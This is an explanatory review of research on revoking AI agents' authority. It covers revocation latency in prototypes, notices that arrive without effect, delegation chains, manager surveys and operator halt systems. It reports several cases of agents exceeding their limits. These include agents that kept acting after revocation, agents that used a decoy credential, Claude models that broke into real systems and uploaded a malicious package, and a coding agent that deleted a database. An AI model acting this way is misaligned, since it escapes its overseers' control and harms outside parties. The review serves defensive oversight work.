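*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker, a program that checks each change an agent proposes to a company's cloud systems. *Optional Traps* (2026) ran attacking agents against a gateway, the software that admits or refuses their requests, and planted a decoy credential for them to find. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) reports what happened when researchers unplugged the hardware key used to verify every process in a computing job. Li, Cai and Bai (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems*, built a blockchain registry for medical agents, with active, suspended and revoked states.

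| Prototype | Set-up | Result | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sovereign Execution Broker* | Three copies of the broker in one private AWS network | 2.6 seconds on average, 5.2 at most | From the revocation until a broker refuses |
| *Optional Traps* | Three agents caught at one gateway | 39, 54 and 59 seconds | From serving the decoy until the agent uses it and loses access |
| *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* | 16 processes in one job | 293 milliseconds for the first process | From removing the key until the process stops |
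| Li and colleagues | Three agents, and up to 50 in a load test, on a local blockchain | Not timed | By their reasoning, at most one new block plus the next transaction |

The broker's result is close to what its polling interval implies. Each copy checks a central service for the current revocation number every 5 seconds, so a revocation at a random moment should take about 2.5 seconds on average to reach it. Checking before every change would remove most of this delay and add little time. A fresh query typically took 2.4 milliseconds, while the broker already added about 137 milliseconds to each change in an AWS firewall rule. But everything ran in one private network, and a query to another company's registry would take longer.

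The 5.2 seconds also do not cover credentials that the broker has already issued. Its temporary AWS credentials last 900 seconds, the shortest time AWS allows, so they can outlast the revocation by almost 15 minutes, although the design restricts what anyone can do with them. Every certificate contains the revocation number that was current when the authority signed it. Revocation raises that number, which invalidates all earlier certificates at once, so honest agents also have to apply again.

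The times in *Optional Traps* mostly measure detection. The gateway revoked an agent the first time it used the decoy, so the 39 to 59 seconds are how long the agents took to try it. The gateway then refused all 58 of their later requests, while the other agents kept their access. No agent managed to export data, but all 90 attempts went to an address that didn't exist. In another run, an honest agent that already had the correct key found the decoy on a debugging page, used that instead and lost its access.

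In the blockchain registry, the software checks an agent's state whenever the agent requests a role or adds an entry to the shared log. Li and colleagues revoked one agent and confirmed that the log rejected its next entry. On Ethereum's main network, which adds a block about every 12 seconds, they expect a delay of one block plus the wait for the next transaction. But in their printed code, registering an agent again sets its status back to active. Any authorised issuer can do this, so one hospital could accidentally undo another's revocation.

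*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) reports that its prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations and 29,000 lookups a second without a visible slowdown. That lookup rate would be enough for 10,000 consumers each making one live check a second. However, the lookups relied mainly on local indexes, which can be out of date after a revocation. *AIP* (2026), a different design from Singla's draft of the same name, has no revocation system in its first version and relies on tokens that last less than an hour. Its tests ran on a single machine.

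None of these tests measured how long a revocation takes to get from one organisation's registry to independent consumers. Xu says OpenAgenet still needs, among other things, broad cooperation across organisations and complete evidence from a live network.

### A revocation that arrives but has no effect

A company can receive notice of a revocation and keep accepting the agent. Liu, Yu and Zhang tested this in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), using 16 machines in one AWS region. An identity server sent a signed notice to two receivers, each of which passed it on to four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between the second receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the sender's records showed a successful delivery.

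| Condition | Calls made after the revocation | Calls that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everything working | 225 | 0 |
| Second receiver cut off from its gateways | 225 | 112 |
| Connection restored | 225 | 0 |

Each call that took effect created a real file or database record. The researchers got the same numbers in all 30 rounds and again on a second set of machines. The share was almost exactly half because the test was set up so that the four isolated gateways handled 112 of the 225 calls, so it does not indicate how often such faults happen in practice. The researchers counted calls and did not measure the delay in seconds.

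They also prove that better record-keeping at the receiver can't solve the problem. Receivers could acknowledge and store the same notice in two different cases. In the first, every gateway then refuses the agent. In the second, the notice never reaches one gateway, which lets a call through. The records up to that point are identical, so any rule that relies on them alone gives the same answer in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the sender needs a receipt from each gateway and evidence that the agent's later calls had no effect. Otherwise, it needs a guarantee that gateways refuse the agent when they lose contact.

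Liu, Yu and Zhang can declare a revocation complete only for a fixed list of gateways and calls over a fixed period. A company can make such a list for its own systems, but an open registry can't, because consumers don't have to sign up to check an agent, so it can't declare a revocation complete in this way. Collecting receipts also takes work. The researchers' monitoring software needed 3.8 seconds to record receipts from 1,024 gateways, even with everything on one machine.

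A further experiment replaced the prepared calls with a working agent that used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, to attempt ten file and database tasks. The researchers revoked the agent's authority after its first tool call and let it decide what to do next. In 20 runs where the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls, all of which failed. In 20 runs where the notice stopped at the receiver, it made 344 more calls, of which 145 changed a file or database. The agent completed only four of 60 tasks correctly across the whole experiment, so the results are better evidence of how much an unstopped agent will try to do than of how much it can achieve. A more capable agent might do more damage with the same number of calls.

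### Delivery methods under attack

The same researchers simulated ten ways of spreading a revocation to 1,000 gateways while someone blocked the official notices to a fifth of them. Push notices with retries, modelled on Singla's AIP, reached only 80% of the gateways. The best method combined push notices with repairs from other gateways and a public log. It reached every gateway, and each wrongly accepted an average of 0.9 calls. Checking a log every 10 seconds also reached every gateway, but each wrongly accepted about 50 calls first.

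In the simulation, live checks needed 600 messages per gateway, and honest agents lost a fifth of their service if the gateways failed closed. Push notices with repairs needed eight messages. That rose to 9.5 when the attacker blocked half the notices, which exceeded the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set in advance. Heartbeat credentials, which stop working when a regular signal stops, needed 12 messages; the design comes from *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026). The simulation simplifies each method, so it is more useful for comparing trade-offs than for predicting how a real registry would perform.

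Another way to contain the damage is to limit the number of actions instead of the time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulates agents that must renew their authority after a fixed number of operations. In one scenario, an agent working on customer records performs 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time. If its authority lasts 60 ticks, it can perform 6,000 operations before renewing. With a limit of 50 operations, it must stop for a check within the first tick. This kind of limit suits an invoicing agent, since 50 altered invoices do the same harm whether the agent sends them in a day or a minute. But an agent working properly would also have to stop if it had a sudden backlog, and a limit of 50 payments would not prevent a first payment of $50,000.

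### Agents with more than one source of authority

In a delegation chain, each agent gets its authority from one source, but in real workflows an agent can have more than one. Suppose the supplier has two office agents, one for domestic sales and one for exports, and each has authorised the same billing agent. If the supplier withdraws the domestic grant, the billing agent should keep working under the export grant. A system that cuts off everything below the withdrawn grant would stop the billing agent anyway.

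*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) defines the right set of agents to revoke as those that could trace their authority back to a trusted source before the withdrawal but can't afterwards. It compares this rule with simpler ones on 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for combining agents. The runs came from 25 combinations of workflow and input, 13 of which had at least one agent with several sources of authority. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn grant wrongly stopped shared agents in 320 cases.

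Revocation can also stop too few agents when work passes between organisations. If the billing agent passes work to a partner company's agent, a revocation that covers only the supplier's registry stops the billing agent but not the partner's. Different organisations shared an agent in eight of the 25 combinations, but the researchers chose the workflows, so this doesn't show how common such sharing is in business.

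Withdrawing several grants together can fail in a less obvious way. Suppose the supplier withdraws both the domestic and the export grant in one request. If the software checks each grant separately, the billing agent will still have the other one each time, and nothing will be revoked. The software has to remove both grants first and then check which agents still have authority. Liu, Yu and Jiang did not test how revocations are delivered, so even a correct list of agents to revoke would still be subject to all the delays described earlier.

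### What managers say they could do

In November 2026, the survey platform Gather asked 214 leaders, on behalf of the company NewCore, whether they could cut off a misbehaving agent in a single step. Two in three said they could not, according to *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026). A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, but the respondents may not be typical of companies in general. Still, the result suggests that many companies have to shut an agent out of one system at a time.

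Companies that gave every agent a named owner were almost three times as likely to have a one-step switch. NewCore's chief executive uses this result to recommend recording the owner in the company's identity provider, the system that issues and cancels logins. This is sensible because somebody has to know whom to call. But the survey can't show that naming an owner makes an agent easier to stop, since companies with good central controls may simply be more likely to have both named owners and a one-step switch. NewCore may also have a commercial interest in the recommendation.

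Other surveys asked about different things, which makes their figures hard to compare:

- 17.5% of respondents to a survey by Salt Security, which sells security software, can interrupt agents automatically, according to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says*. In the same survey, 49.8% reported or suspected unauthorised operations.
- 65% of enterprises have seen agents act beyond their intended scope, in a survey by the research firm EMA that Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports.
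- 41% of organisations say that an agent has led to a security incident, according to Livingston (2026), in *The AI agent kill switch problem*.

An automatic interruption needs no human decision, so fewer companies would be expected to have one than a switch that a person operates. An agent that opens a file it doesn't need has exceeded its scope but may not have caused a security incident. The figures are for organisations, not agents. A company with 1,000 agents and one incident counts the same as a company with two agents and an incident every week, so a registry can't use the 41% to estimate how many revocations to expect.

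All these answers concern what a company can do internally. A manager who can reliably shut off an agent in one step may still have no way to warn the customers who received invoices from it that morning.

### Stopping your own agents and warning everyone else

An operator can stop its own agents quickly because it controls the machines they run on. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The agent specifications allow minutes or hours for some routes. However, the 35 seconds exclude the time people need to notice the problem and decide to give the order, and the order works without anyone outside the company having to know about it.

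The hardware-key test is a smaller example of the same advantage. All 16 processes depended on one device, and the software checked about once a second that it was still present. Removing the device stopped all of them without needing a list of recipients to notify. In earlier runs, the first process stopped after 285 milliseconds and 1.2 seconds. Central control also has a drawback. When 16 agents started at once and each tried to connect to the device, its responses were lost and all 16 stopped, even though the device was genuine.

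*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation paper, distinguishes between ending an agent's current session and permanently removing its identity. An agent that has only lost its session may keep its registration and its relationships with other systems, which someone could exploit later. Staff can remove the identity inside their company with one deletion in the central system, but that system must then separately notify every outside organisation that accepts its logins. The paper recommends the Shared Signals Framework for this, so only partners with an existing connection would be notified.

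An AI agent's effects can spread far beyond its operator. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

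Stopping the model would prevent further uploads, but the repository's staff would still have to delete the package, and anyone who had already installed it would need a separate warning. A registry could tell people to distrust the model's credential without any of them knowing that they had its software on their machines. Revoking an agent also can't restore data it has already destroyed, such as the database deleted by Replit's coding agent, which *The Bureaucracy of Speed* mentions.

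Companies could make their incident reports much more useful to registry designers by stating when the agent first did something suspicious, when somebody noticed, when the operator stopped it, and when the last affected outsider stopped relying on what it had done.

### Agents that a registry can't revoke

A registry can revoke only the agents it lists, because a revocation request needs an identifier and an unregistered agent has none. In NewCore's survey, most leaders were confident they could name every agent running at their company. Yet Zorz reports that six in ten of these confident leaders had found an agent in the past year that their security staff hadn't approved or didn't know about.

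A consumer can protect itself by refusing any agent that isn't in a registry it trusts, but this works only if the agent identifies itself as an agent. Most of the surveyed companies let agents log in as the employee they serve. That login identifies only the employee, so the consumer can't use it to find the agent's registry entry. Surapani and colleagues point out that the agent that chooses an action, the user who requests it, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request can all be separate.

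Suppose an employee's AI assistant is registered but logs in to a supplier's ordering site with the employee's password. The company discovers that the assistant is placing false orders and has the registry revoke it. The ordering site doesn't check the registry, because nothing indicates that the user is an agent. The assistant can keep ordering until somebody changes the password and ends its open sessions. Most of the surveyed companies use three or more sign-in methods, so their staff may have to repeat this in several systems, where the same agent may appear under different names.

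NewCore's chief executive proposes refusing a credential to any agent without an owner. That would help with agents that apply for their own credentials, but it wouldn't stop an employee from giving an agent a password. The ordering site could require someone to touch a physical security key before it accepts a large order, which an agent with only a password can't do. Companies that wanted their agents to order without a person present would then have to give the agents their own credentials, which the site could check against a registry.
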